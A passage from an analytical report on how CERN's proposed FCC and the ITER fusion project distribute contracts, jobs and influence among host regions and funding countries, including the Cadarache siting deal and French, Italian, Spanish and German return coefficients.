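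CERN has engaged WIFO to advise on improving the returns to the countries that fund the FCC, as described in WIFO's *Policy Recommendations to Optimise the National Returns relating to FCC Contributions*. However, a larger share of the contracts would not solve Germany's problem of funding its contribution.

### Support and opposition in the host states

The national and regional authorities have worked with CERN on the FCC for years. A committee set up in 2021 brings together CERN, the French state's regional prefecture, the French and Swiss diplomatic missions in Geneva, the Swiss research secretariat and the Geneva cantonal government. It deals only with the project's local, environmental and economic aspects, so it is a natural place to negotiate over roads, land and jobs. It also gives the hosts early knowledge of the plans. Taking part does not necessarily commit a government to funding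 the project.

The Swiss government has also taken charge of planning for the FCC, as it does for airports and military sites. This could make construction easier, since a single federal procedure would limit the canton's power to object.

French physicists also have a professional interest in the proposed collider, whether or not a French firm wins the contract to dig its tunnel. *Projet FCC du CERN* (Boudoul, Vacavant and Sarazin, 2026) reports that scientists from the nuclear and particle physics institute of the CNRS, France's national research organisation, took part in the public debate.

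Local politicians have been more guarded. French communes near Geneva said in September that they would not approve the project without guarantees, according to WRS's *New CERN collider still under consideration*. That month, 80 elected officials from both countries called for more transparency because they feared the environmental impact (Terra, *Haute Savoie : 80 élus exigent plus de transparence sur le méga-collisionneur*, 2026).

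In October a coalition of environmental, heritage and residents' groups launched an initiative to change Geneva's constitution. According to La Télé's *Initiative au CERN pour donner la parole aux Genevois sur le FCC* (2026), the initiative would require a popular vote whenever the canton gives its opinion on a CERN construction project that needs a permit. The result would become the canton's official position, but the federal government could overrule it. In 1953, 69% of Geneva voters agreed to host the laboratory.

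The campaigners come closer to seeking control than anyone who would profit from the FCC. Christina Meissner, a member of the cantonal parliament, said the aim was to take back power at the local level and accused the cantonal government of giving it all to the Confederation. Builders and suppliers have little reason to want such a vote, which could only delay or endanger their contracts. The communes' demand for guarantees looks more like bargaining, since they could still accept the collider on better terms.

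Opinion also differs between the two host countries. The 2024 cost-benefit study included a survey of about 10,500 people in nine countries on how much they would pay each year towards a new research facility such as the FCC. Among the CERN members surveyed, the median was lowest in France, at CHF 2, and highest in Switzerland, at CHF 20. The French figure is close to the roughly CHF 2.30 per inhabitant that France already pays for CERN, which leaves little room for an increase. National surveys do not measure opinion near the sites, but hosting CERN has not made the French public unusually willing to pay for it.

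### Has host support influenced the decision?

CERN's Council will decide in 2028 at the earliest whether to build the FCC. The draft European strategy for particle physics, which was due for adoption in May 2026, recommended it as the preferred next collider. That month Feresin (2026), in *Can CERN’s $19bn effort to rewrite physics survive a fracturing world?*, wrote that the science was settled but the funding was not. More than 2,400 people took part in France's public debate, which ended on 1 October. The national commission in charge planned to publish its assessment on 3 December, and CERN must then respond (Terra, *Haute-Savoie : fin du débat public sur le futur collisionneur du CERN*, 2026).

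The strategy's stated reasons for preferring the FCC are its broad research programme and mature technology. CERN also considered two machines that would reuse the LHC's 27 km tunnel and so need much less digging, but rejected them because the smaller ring would limit their performance. The scientific case is enough to explain this choice, although a local construction lobby would have wanted the same outcome.

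The fallback option is slightly stronger evidence of host influence. It would cut construction costs by about 15%, partly by reducing the number of experiments from four to two, but would keep the full tunnel and all eight surface sites. Most of the civil engineering would therefore remain while the research programme shrank. This would suit local builders, but the evidence is still weak because the option would also suit physicists who want the tunnel for a later proton collider.

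The two host states do not have enough votes in the Council to approve the FCC by themselves. A project of this size also needs a favourable recommendation from the Finance Committee. If the committee's usual budget thresholds apply, Germany and the United Kingdom could block that recommendation, because together they pay more than 35% of total contributions.

France and Switzerland have more power to stop the FCC than to start it. Even after a vote in favour, CERN could not begin construction without permits from both countries. Either government could use its permits to demand better local terms, such as more money for roads or a different way of removing the excavated rock. Refusing a permit would be less effective for getting more money from Germany, which could leave its contribution unchanged.

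## The contracts traded to bring ITER to France

ITER was not tied to any site, so countries could compete to host it, whereas the FCC would have to be built beside CERN's existing accelerators. Canada, France, Japan and Spain were offering sites in 2002, and in June 2005 France won with Cadarache in Provence, next to a research centre of its atomic energy commission, the CEA. To secure the site, Europe agreed to pay half the construction cost, gave Japan twice its proportional share of the contracts and put Europe's ITER agency in Spain.

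### Cadarache against Vandellòs

Europe first had to choose between Cadarache and Vandellòs, on the Catalan coast. Under the plan at the time, the winning country would pay 10% of ITER's estimated €4.57 billion construction cost, or €457 million, on top of its contribution through the EU budget.

The European Commission asked a panel under David King, the British government's chief scientific adviser, to compare the two sites. The panel found that the host's part of the construction would probably cost €34–274 million less at Vandellòs (ITER Site Analysis Group, 2003). Cadarache's main advantage was its existing fusion laboratory, whose engineers could help with technical problems. The panel thought either site could win the international contest.

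Spain also offered more money. Its government promised new funds, and its parliament backed the bid by 284 votes to 5. The French government told the panel that it would add nothing to its research budget. Local governments in Provence would pay half of France's share, and the rest would come from savings, including the closure of Tore Supra, the fusion machine already running at Cadarache. Shortly before the decision, Spain offered to raise its contribution from €450 million to €900 million, according to Physics World's *EU backs France as ITER site*, but it still lost.

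Spain's consent was valuable, however. All sides agreed that Europe had a better chance with a single candidate, but by mid-November 2003 ministers had failed to agree on one and faced a vote (Times Higher Education, *European candidate for ITER site may have to be decided by vote*, 2003). On 26 November they unanimously chose Cadarache. They also decided unanimously to put the European body for ITER, the future Fusion for Energy, in Spain (CORDIS, *Council reaches a unanimous decision on Europe's ITER candidate site*). Spain also received one of the two European director posts, which Agence Europe's *Council decides on Cadarache for ITER* (2003) called a "consolation prize".

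Hosting F4E's headquarters in Barcelona has brought Spain steady spending, but it gives Spanish firms no right to contracts. The agency's administration has cost an average of about €47 million a year since 2007, and much of that probably went on salaries and offices in the city.

### What France and Provence promised

The local contributions were the idea of Roger Pizot, the mayor of Saint-Paul-lez-Durance, who suggested in July 2001 asking the region's local governments to help pay for ITER, according to the ITER Organization's *Return on investment*. Eight of them agreed. Their pledges appear in *Le dossier du débat public* (2006), a file from CPDP, the commission that ran France's public debate on ITER.

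| Local government | Pledge (€ million) | Purposes listed in the file |
|---|---|---|
| Provence-Alpes-Côte d'Azur region | 152 | Reactor 70, school 55, railway 15, land 12 |
| Bouches-du-Rhône | 152 | Road for components 46 |
| Pays d'Aix | 75 | – |
| Var | 30 | – |
| Vaucluse | 28 | – |
| Alpes-Maritimes | 15 | – |
| Alpes-de-Haute-Provence | 10 | – |
| Hautes-Alpes | 5 | – |
| Total | 467 | |

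The pledges covered 64% of France's direct contribution, which came to €735 million in 2000 prices. The French state and the CEA paid the remaining €268 million. Of the €735 million, €548 million was for building ITER itself, €105 million for preparing the site and its access roads, €55 million for an international school and €27 million for regional development.

France's promises as host state included:

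- 180 hectares of land, free of charge and with water, power and telephone connections
- a double 400 kV power line in place of the single line to Tore Supra, because an ITER experiment would briefly draw up to 620 MW
- a route of about 100 km with wider roads and stronger bridges, for 28 loads of up to 600 tonnes each
- a school in Manosque for about 1,400 pupils, including local children

At least €128 million of the local money, more than a quarter of it, paid for the school, the road, the railway and land, which the region could use itself. The school had 907 pupils in 2023–24, about two thirds of them from ITER families, according to the ITER Organization.

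Local politicians expected an economic return from ITER. Jean-Noël Guérini, president of the Bouches-du-Rhône council, called it "a unique opportunity to boost the economic development of our region", as quoted in the ITER Organization's *Council president renews his commitment to ITER*. An amendment in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of France's parliament, proposed sharing the business tax from ITER's contractors among the departments that had helped to pay for the project. Otherwise, neighbouring departments could have contributed but received little of the tax, because ITER stands in Bouches-du-Rhône.

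The region's prefect, Christian Frémont, said that ITER would not have come to Cadarache without the unanimous financial commitment of local governments (Griffith, 2006, *Financial agreement in support of ITER signed by French regional authorities*). This is plausible, because the national government had refused to add money in 2003. But Spain offered more and lost, so money alone cannot have been enough to win the European round.

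The pledges later looked cheaper because they were fixed sums. By 2010 the estimated construction cost had risen from about €4.5 billion in 2000 prices to €12.8 billion in 2008 prices, and the EU had capped Europe's contribution at €6.6 billion, according to a ministerial reply in the Assemblée nationale. The region eventually offered another €43 million (ITER Organization, *Provence Region pledges an extra EUR 43 million to ITER*). Taxpayers elsewhere therefore bore most of the additional cost of the local building site.

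### The deal with Japan

Canada later withdrew, leaving Cadarache and Rokkasho, a village in Aomori, northern Japan, as the two candidate sites. China and Russia supported Cadarache, while the United States and South Korea supported Rokkasho.

In September 2004 France's research minister, François d'Aubert, tried to break the deadlock by offering a larger direct contribution (Agence Europe, 2004). The offer became part of a plan to start without Japan if necessary, which the research ministry set out in its reply to the Assemblée nationale's *Question écrite n° 51465*. France would raise its share from 10% to 20%, or €914 million. The EU would pay up to 40%, and China and Russia 10% each. The remaining 20% would have to come from new partners, which made the threat to start without Japan less convincing.

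Europe and Japan then negotiated the terms for a "Host" and a "non-Host" before either had given up its bid, so each had some reason to make both roles acceptable. If Japan already expected to lose, though, it had more reason to improve the non-host's terms. The two sides agreed on the terms in Geneva on 5 May 2005. On 28 June, the ministers met in Moscow and named Cadarache as the site in their *Joint Declaration by the Representatives of the Parties to the ITER Negotiations* (2005).

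The terms are in the *Joint Paper* (2005) of the Ministerial Meeting for ITER, attached to the declaration. Europe, as host, agreed to:

- pay 50% of the construction cost, while Japan and each other member paid 10%
- buy components worth 10% of ITER's total procurement from Japan, using its own contribution
- give up a tenth of all ITER staff posts to Japan
- support a Japanese candidate for Director-General
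- let Japan host some of ITER's headquarters functions, including many Council meetings
- spend €339 million on joint fusion research in Japan, the "Broader Approach", with Japan paying the same amount
- support Japan as host of DEMO, the planned successor to ITER, if it became an international project

Japan's candidate, Kaname Ikeda, became the designated Director-General in November 2005.

### What Japan received for its contribution

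Japan's right to supply 20% of the components for 10% of the cost gave it a return coefficient of 2.0:

| Member | Share of construction cost | Share of components | Share of staff | Return coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 50% | 40% | 40% | 0.8 |
| Japan | 10% | 20% | 20% | 2.0 |
| Each of the other four | 10% | 10% | 10% | 1.0 |

These shares predate India's entry in December 2005, which reduced Europe's share of the cost to about 45%. They describe the division the members agreed to, not the contracts that firms eventually won.

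In the French file's estimate, construction would cost €4.57 billion, including €3.86 billion for equipment and buildings. If the €3.86 billion was all the procurement to be divided, Japan would contribute €457 million and supply €772 million of work, or €1.69 for every euro it contributed. An ordinary member would supply €0.84 of work per euro, because part of its contribution would pay for staff and research.

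The Broader Approach could add to Japan's return, depending on who supplied the equipment. Japan's contributions to ITER and the Broader Approach totalled about €796 million. If Japanese suppliers did all the Broader Approach work, Japan would receive €1.82 of work for each euro it contributed. If Europe spent its entire half on European equipment, Japan would receive €1.40. Either was possible, because the *Joint Paper* allowed Europe to contribute in cash or in kind.

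Transferring procurement took about €386 million in orders away from European firms but did not directly raise Europe's contribution, because Europe would have had to buy the components anyway. The €339 million concession for research in Japan, by contrast, was additional public spending.

For Europe as a whole, hosting was a poor way to win contracts. It would have paid €457 million and supplied €772 million of components as the non-host. As the host, it took on €2,285 million of the cost and kept €1,544 million of the procurement. Hosting therefore cost Europe €1,828 million more and brought €772 million of additional work, or 42 cents of work per extra euro, before counting the cost of preparing the site.

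Europe must therefore have wanted more from the site than industrial orders. King's panel said Europe needed to host ITER to keep its lead in fusion research. The host region would also gain from what ITER's staff spent there, whatever their nationality.

This made the concessions much easier for Provence to accept. A Japanese engineer at ITER rents a home in the region as a French one does, so local landlords and shops lost nothing when Europe gave up staff posts. Europe also kept responsibility for ITER's buildings, the work local firms were best placed to win. European component makers lost orders under the deal, but they could be anywhere in the EU.

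Japan's gains were split similarly. The additional orders could go to manufacturers anywhere in the country, while the Broader Approach offered benefits to Rokkasho, the village that had lost the bid to host ITER. In September 2005 Japan's science ministry chose three facilities for the village, according to The Asahi Shimbun's *Ministry eyes 3 ITER-related facilities for Aomori Prefecture* (2005). Rokkasho still has an international fusion research centre, and Aomori's council for promoting ITER was still holding public events in July 2026 (Aomori Prefecture, 2026).

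The compensation did not reach everyone who had hoped to profit from ITER. A property company in Rokkasho had planned to sell land to the project, but five months after the Moscow decision the site was still empty, marked by a billboard (The Japan Times, *Huge tract for ITER sits vacant*, 2005).

### The forecasts behind the bids

Supporters of all three sites forecast thousands of jobs. The French forecasts came from two studies, one by an economic and financial assessment unit in Bouches-du-Rhône and the other by the Institute of Public Economics in Marseille. According to CPDP's *Les enjeux du projet* (2006), the studies predicted that the region would gain 1,400 indirect jobs during construction and 2,400 during operation, and that ITER and its staff would spend €100 million a year there for ten years, then €135 million a year for twenty.

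This adds up to €3.7 billion of spending, eight times the local pledges. Most of that money goes to firms and workers, who spend part of it outside the region, and a council gets back only some of the resulting tax. The forecasts also did not show how many of the workers would otherwise have been unemployed.

The Spanish forecast looked far larger, but it counted each year of work as a separate job. A study by the Autonomous University of Barcelona and CIEMAT, the public research centre behind the Spanish bid, predicted 118,000 jobs, according to El Temps' *L'ITER* (2003). That is an average of about 3,400 jobs over 35 years of construction, operation and dismantling.

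The French forecast was about the same size on that measure. At a public meeting in February 2006, the audience heard that ITER would support 3,500 direct and indirect jobs across France during construction and 4,000 during operation (CPDP, 2006). That makes 115,000 job-years over 30 years. The New York Times (2004) reported that Aomori's officials also predicted 100,000 jobs over ITER's 30-year life. If they were counting job-years, their forecast was an average of about 3,300 jobs at any one time.

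The Spanish study's estimate of local jobs was much less cautious than those in the French studies. It placed 91,000 of its job-years in Vandellòs and L'Hospitalet de l'Infant, which had fewer than 5,000 inhabitants and little of the industry ITER needed. That is an average of 2,600 jobs for 35 years. The French studies placed less than half of the indirect construction jobs in Provence, a region with several large cities.

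Japan's hopes also look too high when compared with ITER's total cost. Its government had expected ITER to boost the economy by about 1.2 trillion yen, or €8.3 billion at the exchange rate in the *Joint Paper*. CPDP put the whole cost of building, running and dismantling ITER at €9.9 billion. Japan could reach €8.3 billion only by counting substantial knock-on effects or by assuming it would win most of the work, which would be difficult because members supply their own components.

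In a more recent forecast for Aomori, published by the prefecture in March (Aomori Prefecture, 2026), a Keio University economist estimated the effects of building and running a future fusion plant. The host country's estimated share of the benefits fell from 77.9% to 45.4% if members divided construction as they do at ITER and Japan did not develop its own supply chain.

### Did France gain any power over ITER?

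The deal gave Europe, as host, less influence than its payments might have justified. Europe had to accept voting weights that would "preclude its predominance" in the ITER Council, and it gave the first Director-General's post to Japan. It paid half the construction cost but received only 40% of the staff posts. Euratom, rather than France, became the legal host.

France mostly took on new duties. A new agency inside the CEA would collect the French contributions, prepare the site and manage ITER's eventual dismantling. It would also present the safety case to French regulators on behalf of the international partners. This work gave French officials close contact with the project and early information, but no right to decide its budget or research programme.

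The French government openly wanted contracts. According to the 2006 file, the state would ensure that French industry benefited fully from ITER's construction and any new technology, and would defend French interests in dealings with F4E and the ITER Organization. These aims are more consistent with a host constituency that wants work for its firms than with one that wants to run the project.

The offers support the same conclusion. France was prepared to pay up to €914 million for the site, and the published terms gave it no additional vote or permanent claim to a senior post in return, though any private demands may have gone unrecorded. France also didn't need to bargain for its strongest formal power, the authority of its nuclear regulators, because that came with the location.

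Europe also promised to support Japan as the host of DEMO, which meant giving up part of its own claim to the machine after ITER. Any contracts that a construction firm in Provence might have lost as a result were a long way off. In 2006 CPDP did not expect DEMO until around 2040, while work on ITER was due to begin in 2008.

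## The French share of ITER contracts

Between 2018 and 2024, French firms received roughly €1.9 billion, or about 60% of what Fusion for Energy (F4E), Europe's ITER agency, paid its contractors. That is about twice France's share of CERN's orders. But France also provides about a third of F4E's funding, so its return coefficient is only around 2, much the same as its coefficient for CERN's purchases as a whole. Italy, which does not host ITER, has a coefficient about as high.

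### Who buys what for ITER

Figures for "ITER contracts" often combine purchases by F4E, the other six members' domestic agencies and the ITER Organization. French firms' chances of winning a contract differ greatly between these buyers.

The other agencies buy mostly from firms in their own countries. Suppose South Korea owes ITER 100 million, 75 million of it in components and the rest in cash. If its agency buys 90% of the components from Korean firms, those firms receive 67.5 million before the ITER Organization places any orders. Paying in kind therefore gives each member a high domestic return without a fair-return rule. French manufacturers also have little chance of winning this work, however good or close to the site they are.

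Europe has made about 36% of the in-kind contributions since 2007, according to Fusion for Energy, and Japan about 19%. So nearly two thirds of the components come from members outside Europe.

France's gain as host has to come from Europe's in-kind contribution, which includes the buildings, and from the ITER Organization's cash. F4E had passed on €2.9 billion in cash to the ITER Organization by the end of 2025. If that was Europe's usual 45% share, all members together had paid about €6.4 billion.

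The division between the two buyers is becoming less clear. In 2025, F4E and the ITER Organization decided to buy the hot cells, which are shielded rooms for handling radioactive components, jointly, according to Fusion for Energy's *Consolidated Annual Activity Report 2025*. In *Enjeux ITER*, a July presentation to suppliers, the head of ITER's buildings programme said that three consortia were competing for the contract (Belpomo, 2026). Europe might also transfer other purchases to the ITER Organization, which would open them to firms from all the members. French builders would keep the advantage of being nearby but face more competitors.

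### French, Italian, Spanish and German shares

Neither Belpomo's presentation nor F4E's annual report gives the value of contracts by country. The annual report only counts contracts and grants, so a small study and a large building each count once.

The best figures by value are in an assessment that Fusion for Energy (2026) commissioned from the consultancies CSIL, Trinomics and Cambridge Econometrics. They cover payments from 2018 to 2024, in 2024 prices. The euro amounts below are the shares multiplied by the totals.

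| | F4E's contractors | Other F4E-related spending |
|---|---|---|
| Total | €3.12 billion | €2.5 billion |
| France | about 60% (€1.9 billion) | 58% (€1.45 billion) |
| Italy | 20.4% (€640 million) | 10% (€250 million) |
| Spain | 12.8% (€400 million) | 22% (€550 million) |
| Germany | 3.5% (€110 million) | 1% (€25 million) |

The first column is much more reliable than the second because it comes from payment records. The second includes cash for the ITER Organization, F4E's own administration and payments to Japan. The economists had no breakdown by country of the ITER Organization's spending, so they assumed that 80% of Europe's cash was spent in France. That assumption accounts for about 50 of France's 58 percentage points. Spain's 22% largely reflects the cost of running F4E in Barcelona.

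Contractor payments are heavily concentrated even when France is excluded. Of the payments to firms in other EU countries, Italian firms received more than half and Spanish firms a third. German firms received 9%, although Germany produces 36% of the industrial value added in the EU outside France. The remaining EU countries together received about 5%.

Buildings, infrastructure and power supplies made up 53% of the payments to contractors and account for most of France's lead. French firms probably received between 15% and 37% of the rest, which consists mainly of magnets, the vacuum vessel and other parts of the machine. The lower figure assumes that French firms did all of the work on buildings, infrastructure and power supplies, and the higher figure assumes that foreign firms did a fifth of it.

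French firms win some of the advanced work. In 2016, F4E awarded three contracts worth €140 million to two French companies (Fusion for Energy, 2016). CNIM, an engineering company, won two worth €80 million, including one for magnets. Spie batignolles, a construction company, won the third.

The ITER Organization appears to publish no breakdown of its contracts by country, so the French share is unknown. Judging by the named contractors, it seems to vary with the type of work. Belpomo listed six firms that already maintain or operate systems at the site: ADF, Dalkia, Assystem, Dietsmann, SPIE and REEL. Most are French, as one would expect for work that needs people on site every day.

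Assembly of the reactor is more international. One of the main contractors is a consortium of the French nuclear company Framatome and four Chinese organisations, according to Power Technology. Another is the Italian manufacturer SIMIC, whose representative presented its work alongside a Chinese contractor's in *ITER Core Machine Assembly* (Reich, Wang and Pamir, 2025). An all-Italian consortium led by Ansaldo Nucleare also won an assembly order, which took Italian firms' total from ITER past €1.2 billion, second only to France (FIRSTonline).

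Contracts with Chinese or Italian firms can still bring money to Provence, because the firms' employees have to live near the site. The assumption that 80% of the cash is spent in France may therefore be reasonable as an estimate of local spending but too high as an estimate of French firms' share of the contracts.

No comparable country figures are available for the other six agencies. They mostly buy from their own industries, so the French share of their contracts is probably small.

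### The claim that French firms won 78%

In February 2025 Métropole Aix-Marseille-Provence, the metropolitan authority for Marseille and Aix-en-Provence, stated that French companies had won 78% of ITER contracts so far. The figure appears in *Attribution d'une subvention à l'association Commissariat à l'Energie Atomique* (2025), a decision to give €30,000 towards the ITER Business Forum in Marseille. The authority named no source and did not say which buyers the figure covered or whether it was a share of the number of contracts or of their value. No earlier publication of the figure has been found.

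The 78% figure cannot be the French share of all ITER work by value. Europe supplies only 36% of the components. French firms could reach 78% only if they had won every contract from Europe and the ITER Organization, and if the ITER Organization had placed about two thirds of all the work. But most of the work consists of in-kind components, and Europe has spent far more on its own contracts than it has contributed in cash.

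A narrower total does not fit well either. Gomet, a Marseille news site, reported ahead of the same forum that ITER had generated nearly €10 billion in contracts. That could be the sum of the roughly €6.8 billion F4E had signed by the end of 2024 and about €3.2 billion from the ITER Organization. Even if French firms had won every ITER Organization contract, they would have needed 68% of F4E's to reach 78% of the total. They did not win every ITER Organization contract, so their share of F4E's would have to be higher still, which is possible only if they did much better before 2018 than afterwards.

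The figure is more plausible as a count of contracts rather than their value, since a building site needs many small local orders. It may also have originally referred only to work on the site, or to the share of French contracts won by firms in Provence. Without a source, it is useless as a measure of France's return, though a local authority repeated it to justify funding an event that promotes ITER contracts.

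### A return coefficient for France

France's share of F4E's contracts is about 60%, but its share of the funding is harder to estimate because France pays partly through the EU budget and partly as host.

F4E's accounts for 2024 and 2025 show combined contributions of €1,194 million (85%) from Euratom, €194 million (14%) from France as host and €17 million (1%) in membership fees. The host payment rose from €60 million in 2024 to €134 million in 2025. The assessment instead used 80%, 19% and 1%, the same split as in a 2018 study.

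The other assumption is that France provides 17.5% of the EU budget, a little more than its share of the EU economy. With the economists' split, France's share of F4E's funding is then:

(80% × 17.5%) + 19% = 33%

It is 29% based on the split in the 2024 and 2025 accounts. France's own membership fee is too small to matter. The table combines these shares with different assumptions about what French firms receive.

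| What counts | French share of funding | French share of contracts | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| F4E's contracts, economists' funding split | 33% | 60% | 1.8 |
| F4E's contracts, funding split from the accounts | 29% | 60% | 2.1 |
| F4E's contracts and its cash to ITER, half of the cash to French firms | 33% | 57% | 1.7 |
| F4E's contracts and its cash to ITER, 80% of the cash to French firms | 29% | 67% | 2.3 |

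A reasonable range is therefore 1.7 to 2.3. If France paid 16% or 19% of the EU budget instead of 17.5%, the results would change by about 0.1. The coefficient excludes land, roads and other help that France gave ITER directly, and counting them would lower it. The last two rows are probably a little too precise because they treat all of the cash as contracts, although some of it pays salaries.

The closest equivalent at CERN is France's coefficient of 2.0 to 2.5 for all purchases, not the official 1.25 for supplies. By that measure, France does about as well from F4E as from CERN. It receives a much larger share of F4E's contracts, but it also pays a much larger share of the costs.

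The payments France makes as ITER's host greatly affect this result. If only the EU budget counted, France's coefficient would be 3.4.

France contributed between €1.6 billion and €1.9 billion to F4E-related spending from 2018 to 2024. French firms received about €1.9 billion from F4E contracts, not counting any contracts from the ITER Organization. They therefore received roughly what France paid, as they do at CERN.

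The same method gives coefficients for the other large suppliers, assuming that Germany provides 24% of the EU budget, Italy 12.5% and Spain 9%:

| Country | Share of F4E's funding | Share of F4E's contract payments | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 29–33% | 60% | 1.8–2.1 |
| Italy | 10–11% | 20.4% | 1.9–2.0 |
| Spain | 7–8% | 12.8% | 1.7–1.8 |
| Germany | 19–20% | 3.5% | 0.2 |

Italy's result shows that a country can get a high return without hosting, but the type of work differs from France's. If French firms received between 15% and 37% of the payments for everything except buildings, infrastructure and power supplies, France's coefficient for that work was only about 0.5 to 1.3. France's return from ITER, like its return from CERN, depends heavily on work that has to be done on site.

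### Whose contract is it?

All these shares depend on assigning each contract to a country, which is difficult for the largest contracts. F4E has signed contracts with 694 companies, and another 2,400 firms have worked as subcontractors. Tables that count only the main contractor leave out the subcontractors' countries.

The French construction company Vinci led the work on the Tokamak building, which houses the reactor. Its partners were Razel-Bec, which is French, and Ferrovial, which is Spanish. VINCI's *ITER : fin des travaux de génie civil du bâtiment Tokamak* puts the workforce at 850 at its peak. The contract was worth about €300 million when F4E signed it, so for each tenth of the work that Ferrovial carried out, about €30 million would go to Spain rather than France, even though the building is in Provence.

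The contract for building services, such as ventilation and electrical systems, was larger, at about €530 million. Subsidiaries of the French energy company GDF Suez, now Engie, won it together with M+W, a German engineering company. If M+W did 40% of the work, for example, its part would be worth €212 million, or 3% of all the contracts F4E has signed, which is nearly as much as Germany's entire 3.5% share of recent payments. A table that credited the whole contract to France because a French company led the consortium would leave out one of the largest German successes at ITER.

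The clearest example of important work won elsewhere in Europe is the contract to make F4E's sectors of the vacuum vessel, the steel chamber that will contain the fusion reaction. F4E hired a consortium of three companies based in Italy, Ansaldo Nucleare, Mangiarotti and Walter Tosto. Each sector weighs about 500 tonnes. More than 150 people from 15 companies worked on the one that Walter Tosto shipped in 2025. The whole vacuum vessel programme accounted for 7% of F4E's contract payments from 2018 to 2024, or about €220 million.

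Unlike a building, a vacuum vessel sector can be made in Italy and shipped to the site, so most of the manufacturing jobs are not in France. The Italian contractors may still have placed some of their orders with French or German suppliers. Measuring those orders would take a study like the one WIFO did of CERN.

The ITER Organization's contracts are just as hard to classify. In 2016 the organization hired a consortium called Momentum to manage the assembly work for €174 million. The British company Amec Foster Wheeler led the consortium, which also included Assystem from France and KEPCO Engineering and Construction from South Korea (ITER Organization, *Un contrat de 174 M€ pour coordonner l’assemblage du Tokamak ITER*, 2016). France's share is zero if the full value is credited to the lead company's country, and €58 million if it is split equally among the three companies.

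Framatome's consortium raises the same problem. It has worked on the reactor since 2019, and its role now includes moving 1,350-tonne sector modules into place, according to Gomet. The contract could count as Chinese, because four of the five partners are Chinese, or as partly French, because the fifth is Framatome.

Subsidiaries also make a contract's nationality harder to determine. Amentum, an American engineering group, was among the main contractors introduced at the July 2026 supplier meeting. Its French subsidiary has about 200 employees and five offices, including one in Saint-Paul-lez-Durance, next to ITER. A contract with that subsidiary would count as French under a rule based on where the bidder is established, although its owners are American.

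These problems affect the figures for Germany and Spain more than those for France in relative terms. Moving €200 million from France's total to Germany's would reduce France's share of recent payments from 60% to about 54% and nearly triple Germany's share.

### Buying without a fair-return rule

F4E has no fair-return rule. It buys under EU financial rules, and its assessment describes its priorities as value for money and transparency. Its industrial policy, adopted in 2012, aims to make the best use of the potential of all F4E members "in line with competition rules", but reserves no contracts for countries with low returns.

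In 2025, F4E awarded 52 procurement procedures worth €304 million:

| Procedure | Number | Value (€ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive procedure with negotiation | 6 | 164 |
| Open procedure | 10 | 119 |
| Negotiated procedure | 36 | 21 |

F4E awarded more than 90% of the value of its new contracts through open or competitive procedures. But it also signed 363 contract changes worth €185 million, well over half the value of the new awards. Such extra work normally goes to the firm that already has the contract, so countries whose firms won many contracts early on can keep their lead for years.

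F4E tries to attract firms from more countries through industrial liaison officers, which CERN also has, and events that introduce small firms to larger ones. These measures help firms bid but do not change which firms win contracts.

The rules may deter some firms. Suppliers told the consultants that tenders were complex, that learning to write a good one could take years and that they often made little profit. Those who had also worked for CERN found its process simpler and more flexible. F4E replied that some of the paperwork is unavoidable because ITER is a nuclear installation. Companies with nuclear experience are likely to find these requirements easier, which may help French firms. A low German share could therefore mean that German companies bid and lost or that they did not bid. The published figures do not show which.

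A comparison with CERN looks favourable to fair-return rules at first:

| | CERN, all orders, 1999–2024 | F4E, contract payments, 2018–24 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the three largest suppliers | 61% | 93% |
| French coefficient | 2.0 | 1.8–2.1 |
| Italian coefficient | 0.6 | 1.9–2.0 |
| German coefficient | 0.3 | 0.2 |

CERN's contracts are spread more widely across countries than F4E's, but CERN's rules probably explain little of the difference. CERN places tens of thousands of orders a year, while F4E has signed 1,430 contracts since 2007. A few very large contracts will favour a few countries under almost any rules. CERN also seldom uses its rules. Germany has a low overall return from both organisations, despite CERN's fair-return rule.

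Excluding buildings, infrastructure and power supplies, F4E paid contractors about €1.5 billion from 2018 to 2024. If F4E had followed CERN's rules and limited tenders had reached 15% of this, the most that CERN expects for its own purchases, they would have been worth about €220 million. German firms would have needed about €490 million more than they received to reach a coefficient of 1.0, so winning every limited tender would have closed less than half the gap.

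A stronger rule could do more, but F4E might have to pay higher prices or split work that one firm should do. The European Space Agency (ESA) goes further than CERN and aligns each country's contracts with its contributions. People interviewed at CERN and ESA for the assessment saw more drawbacks than benefits in such rules. They mentioned weaker competition, staff time spent on fairness between countries, and companies that opened offices abroad just to qualify. They also said the rules could be essential for retaining large contributors. The consultants held only three interviews with these organisations, so the interviews provide a useful list of arguments but weak evidence of how well the rules work.

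### Complaints from other countries

Several people from F4E and public bodies told the consultants that member states were concerned about the distribution of contracts. The assessment does not name the governments or describe any formal complaint. It notes that the imbalance can cause "political friction" and identifies loss of political support as a risk that F4E must manage.

The consultants defend F4E by arguing that ITER needs efficient and coherent purchasing more than it needs geographical balance. They also point out that it makes sense to hire construction and site services in France. This is a good answer to complaints about France's share of the buildings, but it doesn't explain why Italian firms received nearly six times as much as German ones, since neither country is the host. Italian companies may have made better offers, but F4E would have to publish information on bids to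 show this.

The assessment compared F4E's actual spending with a hypothetical tax cut of the same size. It found that, for 2018 to 2024, F4E's spending had raised French value added by €3.6 billion more than the tax cut would have. Compared with the tax cut, value added was €354 million lower in Germany and also lower in the Netherlands, Poland and Romania, while employment was lower in 23 of the 28 countries studied.

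The French figure may be too high. When the economists added the tax cut to their calculation, Germany's result fell by about €680 million, while France's fell by only about €200 million. France's smaller fall is hard to reconcile with their assumption that it pays 19% of the cost as host on top of its share of the EU budget, and so contributes much more than Germany. The model also leaves out whatever Europe may eventually gain from fusion power, which is the reason for building ITER, so Germany could still benefit from the technology even if it loses from the construction contracts.

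EU auditors and the European Parliament have concentrated on problems other than which countries receive the contracts. For 2024, the European Court of Auditors drew attention to the cost of completing Europe's part of ITER, which F4E estimates at €25.8 billion in 2024 prices. The Parliament made 17 observations on F4E's accounts for 2023, which F4E lists under costs and delays, unspent budget, staffing, and ethics and internal controls. F4E told the Parliament that it had dealt with ten of the observations, four were in progress and three required no action.

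## ITER's economic effect on Provence

Firms in Provence-Alpes-Côte d'Azur (PACA), the region around ITER, have won contracts worth about €4.65 billion, ten times what local governments pledged to bring the project there. The effect on employment is much less certain. The best available study covers the period only up to 2014, and its results are consistent with about 1,000 to 3,000 additional private-sector jobs near the site. The local bodies that promote ITER mostly want more work for firms in the region, and there is no public record of them seeking power over the project.

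### Contracts won by firms in the region

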